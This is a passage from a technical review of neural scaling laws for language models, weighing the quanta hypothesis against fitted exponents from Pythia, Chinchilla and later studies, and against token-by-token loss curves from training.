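Michaud and his co-authors measured both exponents on the Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI trained on about 300 billion tokens. They recorded the loss on roughly 10 million tokens for models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. They left out the largest model because it was off the trend, and the other six gave a parameter exponent of 0.083. With $\alpha_N = 0.083$, the relation predicts an exponent of 0.077 for training steps, but the training curves gave 0.037 to 0.06. The Domino effect would raise the prediction to 0.083, which is further from the measured values.

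The miss is hard to interpret because these exponents appear to describe the whole loss, including the floor, while the theory concerns only the reducible part. If a loss *L* contains a reducible part *R* that falls with exponent α, the slope of the whole loss on logarithmic axes is

$$\alpha\,\frac{R}{L}$$

If the loss is 2 nats, of which 0.3 are reducible, a true exponent of 1/3 would look like 0.05 in a fit without a floor. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, fitted a floor to the training curves of four Pythia models and obtained exponents between 0.31 and 0.37. They also used different test text and measured time by adding up the learning rates, but the floor is probably the main reason for the difference. Because the choice of formula can change an exponent from 0.05 to 0.35, these fits can't distinguish an exponent of 0.077 from one of 0.083.

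Kaplan's exponents, also fitted without a floor, are 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data. The quanta hypothesis predicts a smaller exponent for data than for parameters, in this case 0.071. Michaud's team compared exponents from several other studies and found it somewhat encouraging that most results from one large early study had the predicted order. They concluded that the evidence was "too messy to definitively support or contradict our model".

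### Chinchilla and its refit

The best-known fit that does include a floor comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022, in which Hoffmann and colleagues asked how to divide a computing budget between parameters and data. They fitted

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha_N}} + \frac{B}{D^{\alpha_D}}$$

where *E* is the floor and *A* and *B* are constants. Their exponents were 0.339 for parameters and 0.285 for data. The quanta relation predicts 0.253 for data, so the measured value was somewhat closer to the prediction than to equality between the two exponents.

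Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the same formula to 240 data points reconstructed from the original study. They obtained exponents of about 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, so the data exponent is now the larger of the two. With the new parameter exponent, the relation would predict 0.26 for data.

The new order of the exponents is uncertain. The refit put *B* at 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293, whereas the original value was 411. A larger *B* can largely compensate for a larger exponent. For a dataset of 10 billion tokens, raising *B* by one standard error, or 62%, changes the data term by about as much as lowering the exponent by 0.02. The exponents estimated at 0.35 and 0.37 could therefore easily be equal or in the opposite order. The predicted 0.26 is much too far from both for an error of this size to explain the gap.

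The best division of compute gives a sharper version of the test. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*. With the Chinchilla formula, the best model size grows as compute to the power

$$a = \frac{\alpha_D}{\alpha_N+\alpha_D}$$

Substituting the quanta relation gives $a = 1/(2+\alpha_N)$, which is 0.43 when $\alpha_N$ is 0.35, so data should grow faster than model size. Hoffmann's team had reported an interval for *a* only about 0.001 wide. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) re-extracted the data from the published figure and estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping (refitting the formula to many random resamples of the points). The central estimate was 0.50 and the interval was about 0.045 wide, so 0.43 is well outside it. The very narrow interval reappeared when each refit used the common shortcut of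 starting from the solution for the full dataset instead of searching afresh.

The choice of training runs also affects the precision. If every model gets the same number of tokens per parameter, *N* and *D* rise together, and only the difference between the exponents separates the two terms of the formula. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) proves that in this case the variance of the estimate of *A* grows at least as the inverse square of that difference, so halving the difference at least doubles the standard error. This makes the quanta relation harder to test, because its exponents are only 0.09 apart when α is 0.35 and even closer when α is smaller.

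The Domino effect may reconcile the predictions with the Chinchilla result. The Chinchilla models were trained on most of their text only once, using a variant of Adam, so the relevant exponent is the one for steps, which could lie between 0.26 and 0.35. The upper end is compatible with 0.37. But because the theory allows both equal and unequal exponents, neither result supports it strongly.

### When parameters and data are both limited

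The relation compares two limits, one in which data are unlimited and one in which parameters are. Most real training runs fall between them. In the strictest version of the quanta hypothesis, a network learns as many quanta as the scarcer resource allows:

$$n = \min\left(c_N N,\; c_D D^{1/(1+\alpha)}\right)$$

where $c_N$ and $c_D$ are constants. Since larger networks also learn more from the same data, the real transition has to be smoother.

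Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, smooth it by adding the reciprocals of the two limits, which gives a joint law with one outer exponent:

$$L(N,D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N} + \frac{B}{D^{1/(1+\alpha)}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

With unlimited data, this formula reduces to $N^{-\alpha}$, and with unlimited parameters to $D^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$. The Chinchilla formula can have the same two limits, but it adds the parameter and data terms, so a given increase in data lowers the loss by the same amount at every model size. With the outer exponent, the same increase lowers the loss more for a large model than for a small one.

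For example, let α = 0.5 and choose units in which the data term inside the brackets is 1. Eight times as much data reduces that term to 1/4. For a model so large that its parameter term is negligible, the reducible loss falls from 1 to 0.5. For a small model with a parameter term of 4, the loss falls from 2.24 to 2.06, a drop of only 0.17. The Chinchilla formula predicts a drop of 0.5 for both models.

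Coupling of this kind is older than the quanta hypothesis. Kaplan and his colleagues had already used a joint formula with an outer exponent:

$$L(N,D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

where $N_c$ and $D_c$ are constants. It assumed nothing about discrete skills. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that this formula ties the two exponents together, so one can't fit them independently. *Skaling* (2026) removes that restriction by raising the sum of the two Chinchilla terms to a free power *k*:

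$$L(N,D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{a_N}} + \frac{B}{D^{a_D}}\right)^{k}$$

Setting the power *k* to 1 recovers the Chinchilla scaling law. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026), letting *k* vary improved the fit and gave better predictions for a 1.7-billion-parameter model left out of the fit. The Chinchilla law was least accurate at extreme combinations of model size and data.

The single-resource exponents in the *Skaling* formula are $ka_N$ and $ka_D$. The fit leaves both free, so it could test the quanta relation, which the quanta-style joint law assumes.

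### A joint law for repeated data

Xu's team studied training with plenty of compute but little text, so that a model passes over the same text many times. Michaud and his co-authors proposed their threshold of τ examples per quantum for this situation. Xu's team trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100, 200, 300 and 400 million unique tokens of web text. For each of the 20 combinations, they searched for the best number of passes, learning rate and weight decay. The best settings used between 16 and 64 passes.

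They also proposed a more flexible law, SoftQ, in which a constant ρ controls how sharply one limit gives way to the other:

$$L(N,D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\rho}} + \frac{B}{D^{\rho/(1+\alpha)}}\right)^{\alpha/\rho}$$

Here *D* counts only unique tokens. With ρ = 1, the formula is the quanta-style law. With ρ = α, the outer exponent is 1 and the formula becomes Chinchilla's, with exponents that obey the quanta relation. As ρ grows without limit, the transition approaches the strict minimum. With ρ = 1 + α, the formula is Kaplan's with the same pair of exponents and an added floor.

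The comparison included a law by Muennighoff and colleagues, which extends Chinchilla with diminishing returns for repeated data and excess parameters. Xu's team fitted each law to all 20 of their results and, separately, to 16 results from a study by Kim and colleagues. They also fitted each law to only the three smaller data budgets and used those fits to predict the results at 400 million tokens. The table gives the root-mean-square errors in nats.

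| Law | Fitted constants | All 20 results | Predicted 400M results | Kim's results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Quanta-style | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The quanta-style law had about half the error of the Chinchilla law and used one fewer constant. SoftQ's errors were smaller still, about the size of the chance variation between training runs. At 1.4 billion parameters and 100 million tokens, one run's loss was 0.007 nats below the average of five seeds.

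Chinchilla's errors also had the pattern that a missing interaction would produce. At 400 million tokens, it predicted a loss 0.060 too low for the smallest model and 0.017 too high for the second-largest, so it overestimated how much the smallest model would gain from the extra text. According to the fitted SoftQ law, going from 100 to 400 million tokens lowers the loss by 0.26 nats for the smallest model and 0.44 for the largest.

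This is good evidence that parameters and data interact, but much weaker evidence for quanta. The single-resource limits don't determine a joint law, and Xu and colleagues describe adding the reciprocals as a convenient smooth interpolation. Gradually learned components could have the same limits and interpolation. The quanta hypothesis also doesn't predict a value for ρ, which was 0.80 on their own results and 1.45 on Kim's. Both values are far above α, which counts against simple addition. On Kim's results, ρ is fairly close to 1 + α, so Kaplan's 2020 formula would probably fit about as well.

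The fitted exponents are a bigger problem. SoftQ gave α = 0.14 with a floor of 0.31 nats on Xu's results, but α = 0.59 with a floor of 2.44 nats on Kim's. Both studies used text from the same collection, so the skill frequencies, and therefore α, should have been about the same. When Xu and her colleagues left out the 400-million-token results, the fitted floor fell to almost zero, yet the fit still predicted those results very accurately. So the law can interpolate well and extrapolate a short distance without identifying the exponent that the quanta hypothesis is about. A lower floor goes with a lower exponent, as in the two treatments of Pythia.

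One result favours the hypothesis. The Chinchilla formula leaves both exponents free, and its fits gave 0.52 for parameters and 0.29 for data on Xu's results, and 1.16 and 0.46 on Kim's. In both cases the parameter exponent is larger, as predicted, and the data exponent is about 14% below its predicted value (0.34 for Xu and 0.54 for Kim). However, this evidence comes from the formula that fitted worst. A stronger test would free the data exponent in SoftQ and check whether it settles near α/(1+α), ideally over a much wider range of data than a factor of four.

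### Predicting the data exponent from text

Fitting exponents to losses does not explain where the exponents come from. In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta and colleagues calculate the data exponent from two properties of the text, without using the scaling curve they want to predict.

One property is how much context helps predict the next token. The uncertainty about that token falls towards its limit as $h^{-\gamma}$ when the previous *h* tokens are known. The other property is how quickly statistical links between tokens weaken with distance. Cagnetta's team compared how often each pair of tokens occurs *h* positions apart with how often it would occur by chance. They found that the strongest link weakens roughly as $h^{-\beta}$.

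A limited dataset hides the weaker links. With *D* training tokens, random fluctuations in the measured pair frequencies are proportional to $D^{-1/2}$, so the model can detect links only up to the distance at which the signal is about as large as this noise:

$$h^{-\beta} \approx D^{-1/2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad h \propto D^{1/(2\beta)}$$

If the model makes good use of all the context within that distance, most of its reducible loss comes from the context beyond it. The loss then falls as

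$$L - L_\infty \propto h^{-\gamma} \propto D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

The predicted data exponent is 0.185 ± 0.013 for TinyStories, a collection of short synthetic children's stories (from γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88), and 0.141 ± 0.025 for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles (from γ = 0.265 and β = 0.94). Cagnetta and his co-authors trained small GPT-2 and LLaMA-style transformers on different amounts of each text. The measured exponents overlapped the predicted ranges over most of the TinyStories curve and all of the WikiText curve.

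The learning curves for different context lengths nearly coincided after the data was rescaled by $h^{2\beta}$ and the loss by $h^{-\gamma}$. This is a more demanding test than measuring a single slope, because the same two exponents have to align all the curves.

The prediction depends on trained models as well as word counts. Cagnetta's team estimated γ from the models' losses at different context lengths, because reliable counts for long contexts would need far too much text. Several kinds of model, including some that weren't transformers, gave consistent values. The theory also assumes that the model quickly learns to use context within reach, and a direct check for contexts of up to 12 tokens supported this. However, the whole test covered contexts of only a few tens of tokens, and in WikiText the links between tokens weaken according to a different power law at longer distances.

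This resembles the quanta hypothesis in that each context length becomes useful at its own threshold of data, with shorter contexts first, so each extra stretch of context could be called a quantum. On WikiText, doubling the usable context takes about 3.7 times as much data. But the derivation doesn't need the loss to drop suddenly at the threshold, since links emerge from the noise gradually as data accumulate. The match between the rescaled curves shows only that the improvements have the same shape at different scales.

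Cagnetta's theory also differs from the simple quanta hypothesis, in which α sets both how quickly the remaining loss shrinks and how much data each further skill requires. If context lengths were quanta of that kind, 2β would equal 1 + γ, but on TinyStories 2β is 1.76 and 1 + γ is 1.33. Cagnetta's theory keeps the two quantities separate, as a discrete theory could if skills differed in value. It doesn't cover model size, so it can't be used to test the relation between the parameter and data exponents.

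### Are the exponents universal?

Liu and Gore argue that the exponents hardly depend on the text at all. Their formula for a large, well-trained transformer is

$$L = L_0 + \frac{c_\tau}{\tau^{1/3}} + \frac{c_m}{m} + \frac{c_\ell}{\ell}$$

where τ is the sum of the learning rates over training, *m* is the width and ℓ is the number of layers. The 1/3 comes from the softmax function and the 1/*m* from interference between features in superposition. For depth, they argue that many layers make similar small corrections with partly independent errors, which average out as 1/ℓ. Different text or a different architecture should mainly change the coefficients $c_\tau$, $c_m$ and $c_\ell$.

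A model of width $m$ and depth $\ell$ has roughly $N = 12m^2\ell$ parameters. For a given $N$, the loss is lowest when width and depth grow in a fixed ratio, each as $N^{1/3}$. The width and depth terms of the loss then both shrink as $N^{-1/3}$. If each training step uses new text and τ grows in proportion to the amount of data, the data exponent is also 1/3. Liu and Gore therefore predict equal exponents for parameters and data, while the quanta relation gives a data exponent of 1/4 when the parameter exponent is 1/3. Equal exponents also imply that model size should grow as the square root of compute.

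Chinchilla's refitted exponents of 0.35 and 0.37 are both close to the predicted 1/3, and the estimate of 0.50 for the division of compute exactly matches the value expected from equal exponents. Liu and Gore also found good agreement with Farseer, an independently trained family of models, but Farseer's width and depth always grow in proportion, so its results can't separate their effects. Pythia covers a narrow range of sizes and tests the width and depth terms only weakly. Liu and Gore excluded its two smallest models from that part of the fit, along with Chinchilla runs that had too little training data. These exclusions are reasonable because the formula should hold only for large, well-trained models, but the exponents could differ outside that range.

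Their formula adds its terms, and they treat interactions between the terms as small corrections. Xu's results and the OpenEuroLLM fits suggest these interactions can matter. Liu and Gore also suggest that, once a dataset is large and varied enough, further progress may depend more on extra training steps than on new text. Xu's models clearly still needed new text, since even the best-tuned repetition left a large gap between training on 100 million tokens and training on 400 million. Those datasets may have been too small for the universal formula to apply.

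Cagnetta's data exponents of 0.14 and 0.19 are also evidence against a universal exponent of 1/3. Liu and Gore propose that the two theories describe different stages of training. Early on, a model's predictions are spread over many tokens and the statistics of the text determine the exponent. Later, the predictions become sharply peaked and the softmax determines it. This is plausible, but testing it requires an experiment that follows one model from one exponent to the other. The small transformers that Barkeshli and his colleagues trained also suggest that exponents can depend on the data, since their parameter exponent fell from about 1 to 0.5 as the text became more complex.

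The three mechanisms behind the universal exponents are all compatible with discrete skills but don't require them. If the mean loss depends mostly on the gradual refinement of skills a network has already learned, the measured exponents contain almost no information about how those skills first appeared.

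## Token-by-token losses during language-model training

An average can hide sudden learning, so researchers measure the loss on each token separately. They save copies of a language model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and test every checkpoint on the same text. The curves for single tokens look very different from the curve for the mean loss. Some drop steeply, some drift downwards and some rise for long stretches, but a given token follows much the same curve in separate training runs.

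Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, examined six OPT models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. They classified tokens by whether their perplexity, the exponential of the loss, fell, rose or stagnated from a given checkpoint onwards. About 40% of tokens fitted none of these categories. Stagnant tokens became more common as training continued, and most were prepositions, determiners and punctuation marks. Tokens whose perplexity rose in the 1.3-billion-parameter model also rose in perplexity at first in larger models, but later fell again.

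When Xia and colleagues plotted the token curves against each model's overall perplexity instead of its training compute, models of different sizes largely followed the same path. Two models with the same mean loss therefore make similar predictions, even if one is much larger. This suggests that models learn in a common order. It is little evidence of how suddenly they learn, because the team fitted a straight line to each token's perplexity, and that line can slope downwards whether the perplexity drops sharply or declines slowly.

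In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained the same 124-million-parameter model five times, with a new seed and a new order of the training text each time. They tracked the loss on one million tokens at 222 checkpoints per run. Many tokens' losses rose and fell suddenly, and these changes recurred across runs. A typical token's loss curve in one run was closer to its own curve in another run than to 99.93% of other tokens' curves. A chance event in one run, such as an unusual batch of text, can't explain a drop that happens in all five.

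Chang and colleagues also estimated when the model learned each token, as the point where a smoothed loss curve first got halfway from chance to its minimum. These times correlated at 0.84 between runs, and the models learned frequent tokens earlier. At around step 1,000, the models' predictions were closest to the overall frequencies of tokens. They then most resembled predictions based on counts of token pairs, then of three, four and finally five tokens in a row.

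Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found the same stages in transformers and two other architectures, at sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Three simple quantities explained up to 98% of the variance in the models' word-level predictions: the word's frequency, its probability given the few words before it, and its similarity in meaning to the context. The models could still have learned thousands of separate skills, because words differ so much in how predictable they are that a skill that greatly improves some predictions may account for only a tiny share of the variance.

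A regular order of learning doesn't favour either side, because kernel theory also predicts one. Learning more requires measuring the shape of each token's loss curve and working out how the curves add up.

### A learning time for every token

Wang and colleagues tried to rebuild the mean loss curve from the loss curves of single tokens. They considered three possible sources of the power law: the training process as a whole (for example, noise or the learning-rate schedule), a power law in each token's loss, or the model learning different tokens at different times. In three runs with different seeds, the loss on a given token dropped at about the same time and in about the same way, which is evidence against noise. The example curves stayed on a plateau, dropped and then levelled off, a shape that doesn't fit a power law.

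They therefore fitted the loss on each token *i* with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

$$\ell_i(a) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \frac{\Delta_i}{1+e^{\lambda_i(a-\tau_i)}}$$

Here *a* is the position on a scaling axis, such as the number of training steps, and $\ell_i^{\text{post}}$ is the loss after the drop. The learning time $\tau_i$ is the halfway point of the drop, $\Delta_i$ is its size, and $\lambda_i$ is its sharpness. The transition width, from 10% to 90% of the drop, is $4.4/\lambda_i$. The fit also allows the loss to rise, because the model gets worse at predicting some tokens during training.

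The rate at which a fitted curve falls has a single peak, at $\tau_i$. Wang and colleagues call this peaked curve the token's learning pulse. They shifted all the pulses so that their peaks lined up and averaged them, which gave one shared pulse, *g*. The learning-time spectrum, *p*(τ), records what fraction of tokens have each learning time. If all tokens really have about the same pulse, the mean loss falls at the rate

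$$-\frac{dL}{da} \approx \int p(\tau)\,g(a-\tau)\,d\tau$$

This convolution puts a copy of the shared pulse at every learning time and adds the copies. For example, if 1% of tokens have their learning times in some stretch of training and the loss on each falls by 0.8 nats, the mean loss falls by about 0.008 nats over that stretch.

A power law in the loss then requires a power law in the spectrum of learning times. If the reducible loss falls as $a^{-\alpha}$, its slope falls as $a^{-(\alpha+1)}$, and the density of learning times must fall at the same rate. With $\alpha = 1/3$, about 1/22 as many tokens would be learned at a step late in training as at a step one-tenth as far into training.

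The main test on the step axis used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of text. The paper describes this model as dense, but according to its appendix, the main experiments used mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the network. The average of the fitted curves closely matched the measured mean loss. When Wang and colleagues divided the tokens into 40 groups by learning time, the groups had very similar pulses. The spectrum had a long, nearly power-law tail, and the convolution closely matched the measured slope of the loss.

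The learning times were also plausible. On average, the model learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages first, then mathematics and factual material, then reasoning and question answering, and finally code. It learned rare tokens later than common ones, and tokens that need more context later than those that need less. The team defined the context a token needs as the shortest length that recovered 90% of the model's full performance on that token. The average learning time rose steadily with this length, up to contexts of more than 256 tokens.

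Wang and colleagues suggest that the long tail reflects the hierarchical structure of language. Suppose that there are $m^{\ell}$ regularities at level ℓ of complexity, that each occurs with a frequency proportional to $q^{-\ell}$, and that the time needed to learn one grows as $s^{\ell}$. A token's learning time is that of the last regularity it needs. To get from regularities to tokens, one also has to weight each regularity by its frequency, a step that the paper leaves out. The share of tokens at level ℓ is then proportional to $(m/q)^{\ell}$, which shrinks if *q* is larger than *m*, and the loss still to come after time τ is proportional to

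$$\tau^{-\ln(q/m)/\ln s}$$

If learning time is inversely proportional to frequency, *s* equals *q*, and the exponent is $1-\ln m/\ln q$. If frequencies also fall as $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, the ratio of logarithms is 1/(α+1), so the exponent is α/(α+1), as in the quanta hypothesis. The argument requires no assumption about how suddenly a model learns each regularity.

### The same fit across data and model size

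The data and model-size axes require a separate training run for each point. For data, Wang and colleagues trained a 290-million-parameter mixture-of-experts model on between 1 and 35 billion tokens, in a sweep of 50 runs that also searched for good training settings. For model size, they trained 60 models of about 400 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens each. They measured size by computation per token, because parameter count is less informative for models that use only some of their parameters at a time. The 300-billion-token run was a separate experiment, so no 6-billion-parameter model was trained on that much data.

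In each sweep, the team took the best loss at each budget and fitted a sigmoid to each token's loss along the new axis. The results resembled those for training steps, with a long-tailed spectrum and a convolution that matched the slope of the loss.

The model-size result is the weakest evidence for sudden learning, because computation per token varied by a factor of only 12. In the manifold account, the loss on a single prediction might fall as $N^{-1/3}$, a gradual drop to 44% of its starting value over that range. A sigmoid centred at or below the smallest model can fit such a curve well. Ruling out this gradual decline would require many tokens whose loss has a clear plateau on both sides of the drop, within the range of sizes tested.

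Wang and colleagues also checked that their results didn't depend on mixture-of-experts models, their own data or one way of dividing text into tokens. They trained a dense model with 19 million parameters on 3 billion tokens in four combinations of data and tokenizer. They then calculated R², which is 1 if the convolution reproduces the slope of the loss perfectly.

| Training data | Tokenizer | R² |
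|---|---|---|
| Original mixture | Qwen 2 | 0.955 |
| Remixed | Qwen 2 | 0.971 |
| StarCoder (code) | Qwen 2 | 0.988 |
| StarCoder (code) | DeepSeek V3 | 0.955 |

So the description works in several settings, although these models are tiny. All four tests were also on the step axis.

### Arithmetic with a chosen spread of difficulty

Researchers can't control how many tokens in real text are hard to learn, so Wang and colleagues turned to modular arithmetic. The model evaluates expressions that use addition, subtraction and multiplication, then gives the remainder after division by 23. Expressions range in length from 1 to 10, and longer ones are harder. The loss is computed only on the final answer, so each problem has one loss curve. A model that guesses among the 23 possible answers has a loss of 3.1 nats, while one that can solve the problem has a loss near zero.

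The team trained an eight-layer transformer for 400,000 steps on problems whose lengths were equally common. It learned short expressions before long ones. The loss on individual problems stayed flat, dropped steeply, then flattened again. The mean loss fell almost in a straight line, with no clear power-law stretch. A second model, trained on problems whose lengths $L$ had frequencies falling roughly as $L^{-2}$, also learned the lengths in order, and the convolution again matched the slope of its loss.

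The uniform case shows that sudden drops don't produce a power law by themselves, because the shape of the mean curve depends on the spread of learning times. The power-law case is limited evidence, because Wang and colleagues changed the test problems along with the training problems, and ten difficulty levels are too few to test a scaling exponent. Arithmetic is also more likely to be learned suddenly, since knowing how to evaluate only part of a long expression rarely helps a model get the answer.

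Comparing the two models suggests that learning order is fairly stable. For each of the 5,955 test problems that both models learned within the observed range, the team counted how many of the others each model had learned earlier. The two counts had a correlation of 0.87. Agreement was weaker for problems learned late, so a problem's learning time in one run is only a rough guide to its learning time in another.

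### Training on tokens at the right time

If learning times are real, showing a model the text it is about to learn should help. Wang and colleagues trained a 290-million-parameter model and estimated learning times for a billion tokens of candidate text. They ranked text samples by the fraction of each sample's tokens with learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They then resumed training at step 2,000 with more of the highest-ranked samples and fewer of the lowest-ranked ones. Loss on ordinary validation text fell 11% faster than with the original mixture.

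In the arithmetic experiments, the team divided the problems into 100 groups by learning time and moved 10 percentage points of the training mixture from problems learned very early into one of the groups. When training resumed a quarter of the way through, adding to groups 25 to 30 helped most. The best groups were 50 to 60 at the halfway point and 70 to 90 at three quarters. With the best choices at these three points, the model reached a target loss 2.3, 3.4 and 5.6 times as fast, respectively. The loss on individual problems dropped earlier but not more steeply.

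This is good evidence that learning times measured in one run contain useful information, but not that the drops are sudden. If the loss on a component decays gradually as $e^{-pt}$, where *p* is its frequency, then at time *t* it falls at a rate of $pe^{-pt}$, which is greatest for components with *p* = 1/*t*. A model that learns gradually therefore also improves most on a particular band of components at any given moment, and that band moves towards rarer components as training continues.

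In another experiment, Wang and colleagues got the same gain without sigmoids. They fitted a power law to the loss on each sample of text, predicted how much further it would fall, and favoured the samples with the largest predicted drop. This made training about 1.12 times as fast. A sample contains many tokens, so its loss can be smooth even if the tokens' losses aren't. But the speed-up doesn't depend on finding steps in the loss.

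### How much a sigmoid fit assumes

A sigmoid fit returns a centre and a width for any falling curve, even one without a step. Near its centre, a very wide sigmoid is almost a straight line. Far beyond its centre, $1/(1+e^{z})$ is almost equal to $e^{-z}$, so a sigmoid centred before training begins can reproduce an exponential decay nearly perfectly. A close fit therefore doesn't show that token losses have plateaus. Wang and colleagues say they use the sigmoid as a simple way to extract the main drop from noisy data and don't claim that learning follows it exactly.

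Better evidence would come from fitting sigmoids, exponentials and power laws to the same tokens and comparing how well each predicts checkpoints left out of the fit. The paper doesn't report such a comparison. It rejects power laws for single tokens based on example curves, and the team picked tokens with a strong signal for the largest gallery. Those examples do have plateaus before the drop, which an exponential decay lacks, so some tokens are learned this way, but it's unclear how many.

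*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* reaches a nearly opposite conclusion from similar measurements. In OLMo-2 models trained with several token budgets, the loss curves for individual tokens were often noisy, varied widely and had no obvious shared form, though power laws fitted a substantial fraction of them well. The mean loss followed a clean power law only after averaging over enough tokens. Both papers attribute the smoothness to averaging, but they differ on the shapes of the curves being averaged. When the noise is large, a sigmoid and a power law may fit the same token about equally well, so the choice of curve can decide the result. Wang and colleagues have released their code and the losses on a million tokens, so others can now run the missing comparison between the two fits on the same data.

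The reconstruction of the mean loss is also partly circular, because the spectrum and the shared pulse both come from the fitted curves. If those curves fit the tokens well, their average must match the mean loss, whatever the reason for the good fit. Only replacing each token's own pulse with the shared one could break the match, and it is unlikely to. If the pulses are narrow compared with the scale on which the spectrum changes, the convolution is the spectrum times the average drop, and the shape of the pulse has no effect.

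Wide pulses needn't spoil the result either. Suppose that a token's transition width is *c* times its learning time, so late tokens take much longer to learn than early ones, and that the spectrum falls as $\tau^{-s}$. Let *G* be the common shape of the pulses after rescaling them to the same width. The slope of the loss is then proportional to

$$\int_0^\infty \tau^{-s}\,\frac{1}{c\tau}\,G\!\left(\frac{a-\tau}{c\tau}\right)d\tau \;\propto\; a^{-s}$$

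This has the same exponent as the spectrum, as it would with a shared pulse of fixed width. The calculation is another form of the earlier result that the shape of each drop doesn't affect the scaling exponent. A reconstruction could therefore get the power law right even if its assumption about the pulses were wrong.

High values of R² don't remove this problem. With an exponent of 1/3, the slope of the loss shrinks 464-fold as training time grows 100-fold. If Wang and colleagues calculated R² from the plain values of the slope, it mostly measures the fit early in training, and a large relative error later would barely lower it. A useful control would be to simulate tokens that are learned gradually, add realistic noise and run the whole analysis on them. If R² were still above 0.95, such a value would not be evidence of sudden learning.

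### Do late tokens take longer to learn?

Transition widths can test the theories without relying on the reconstruction. This is an inference from the published results that Wang and colleagues don't draw. If frequency sets the speed of learning, a component that is a tenth as frequent should take ten times as many steps to learn, and its transition should span ten times as many steps. With a shared pulse, early and late tokens instead have the same transition width.

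The comparison depends on whether the sigmoid is a function of the number of steps or of its logarithm. The widths are probably the same in steps, since the paper's equation uses plain *a* and the paper never mentions a logarithm. It also divides learning times into intervals of equal width and gives them as ordinary step numbers. If the sigmoid used the logarithm, a shared pulse would mean that every token's loss drops over the same ratio of training times, which is what frequency-driven learning predicts.

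The predictions then differ greatly. For example, one token might be halfway through its drop at step 10,000 and another at step 100,000.

| Account | Width for the early token | Width for the late token |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential decay at a rate set by frequency | 32,000 steps | 320,000 steps |
| Ziyin's growth equation, starting at one ten-thousandth of full strength | 4,400 steps | 44,000 steps |
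| Shared pulse, set here to 4,400 steps | 4,400 steps | 4,400 steps |

The growth equation describes a fairly sharp drop and exponential decay a very gradual one, but neither matches the shared pulse. So if the widths really are equal, the result is evidence against the idea that frequency alone determines how fast a component is learned, whether suddenly or gradually. Equal widths would fit a process in which a skill starts developing only after something else has happened, and then develops at a speed that depends little on its frequency. The strict form of the Domino effect is one such process, since each skill takes the same time to learn once its turn comes. Learning that starts only once a skill's prerequisites are in place might be another.

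The paper's figures for different kinds of text also suggest that transition width does not grow in proportion to learning time. Code has the latest average learning time, so if frequency drove learning, we would expect it to have the widest transitions. Instead, it has the highest median sharpness, 14% above the overall median. English factual material is learned earlier but has the widest transitions, with a sharpness 16% below the overall median. These differences are small.

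However, the evidence that late and early tokens in real text have the same pulse is limited, consisting mainly of a plot of the 40 groups. The team compared sharpness with learning time for individual examples only in the arithmetic task, where it found no strong trend. But every length was equally common in that task, and problems were learned late because they were hard, so frequency-driven learning implies nothing about widths there.

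The equal widths could also be an artifact of the method. Lining up noisy curves at their steepest points and averaging them always produces a peak, even if the curves contain only noise. Late in training, when the real improvements are small, the fitted drop may be a random fluctuation, and these fluctuations may last about as long at step 100,000 as at step 10,000. Drops much wider than the training run can't show their full width. The limitations that Wang and colleagues list are the computation the analysis requires, the limited range of models and the need to reweight whole samples instead of single tokens, which leaves open whether the method produced the equal widths.

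The median drop in loss is about 0.8, presumably in nats, which means that the probability of the correct token roughly doubles, for example from 20% to 45%. That is a real improvement, but the model does not go from being unable to predict the token to predicting it reliably. If these tokens depend on quanta, most of them must be polygenic, or learning the missing quantum must improve prediction less than the word "skill" suggests.

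### Splitting the loss by direction as well as by token

Polygenic tokens, whose prediction depends on several skills, are the main obstacle to analyzing single-token loss curves, because several sudden drops can add up to a gradual decline. Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore track each token's loss separately and split every change in it according to how the model's parameters moved.

All the parameters together define a point in a space with one dimension per parameter, and training moves that point. The method, called POLCA, chooses a set of perpendicular directions *b* in this space. For a small move from parameters $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$, the change in the loss on example *x* is approximately

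$$\ell(x;\theta_{t+1})-\ell(x;\theta_t) \approx \sum_b \big(b\cdot\nabla \ell(x;\theta_t)\big)\,\big(b\cdot(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)\big)$$

To find how much movement along a direction *b* contributes to the change in an example's loss, POLCA multiplies the slope of the loss along *b* by how far training moved in that direction, then adds a correction for curvature. Summing these contributions over training gives the example a separate loss curve for each direction. If each skill corresponds to movement in its own direction, a token that needs two skills has a drop on each of two curves, even if its total loss shows only one long decline.

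Kangaslahti and colleagues took the directions in which the average loss curved most sharply at successive checkpoints. They discarded directions along which the average loss rose over training. Then they looked for groups of tokens with similar curves along each remaining direction, so one token can belong to several groups.

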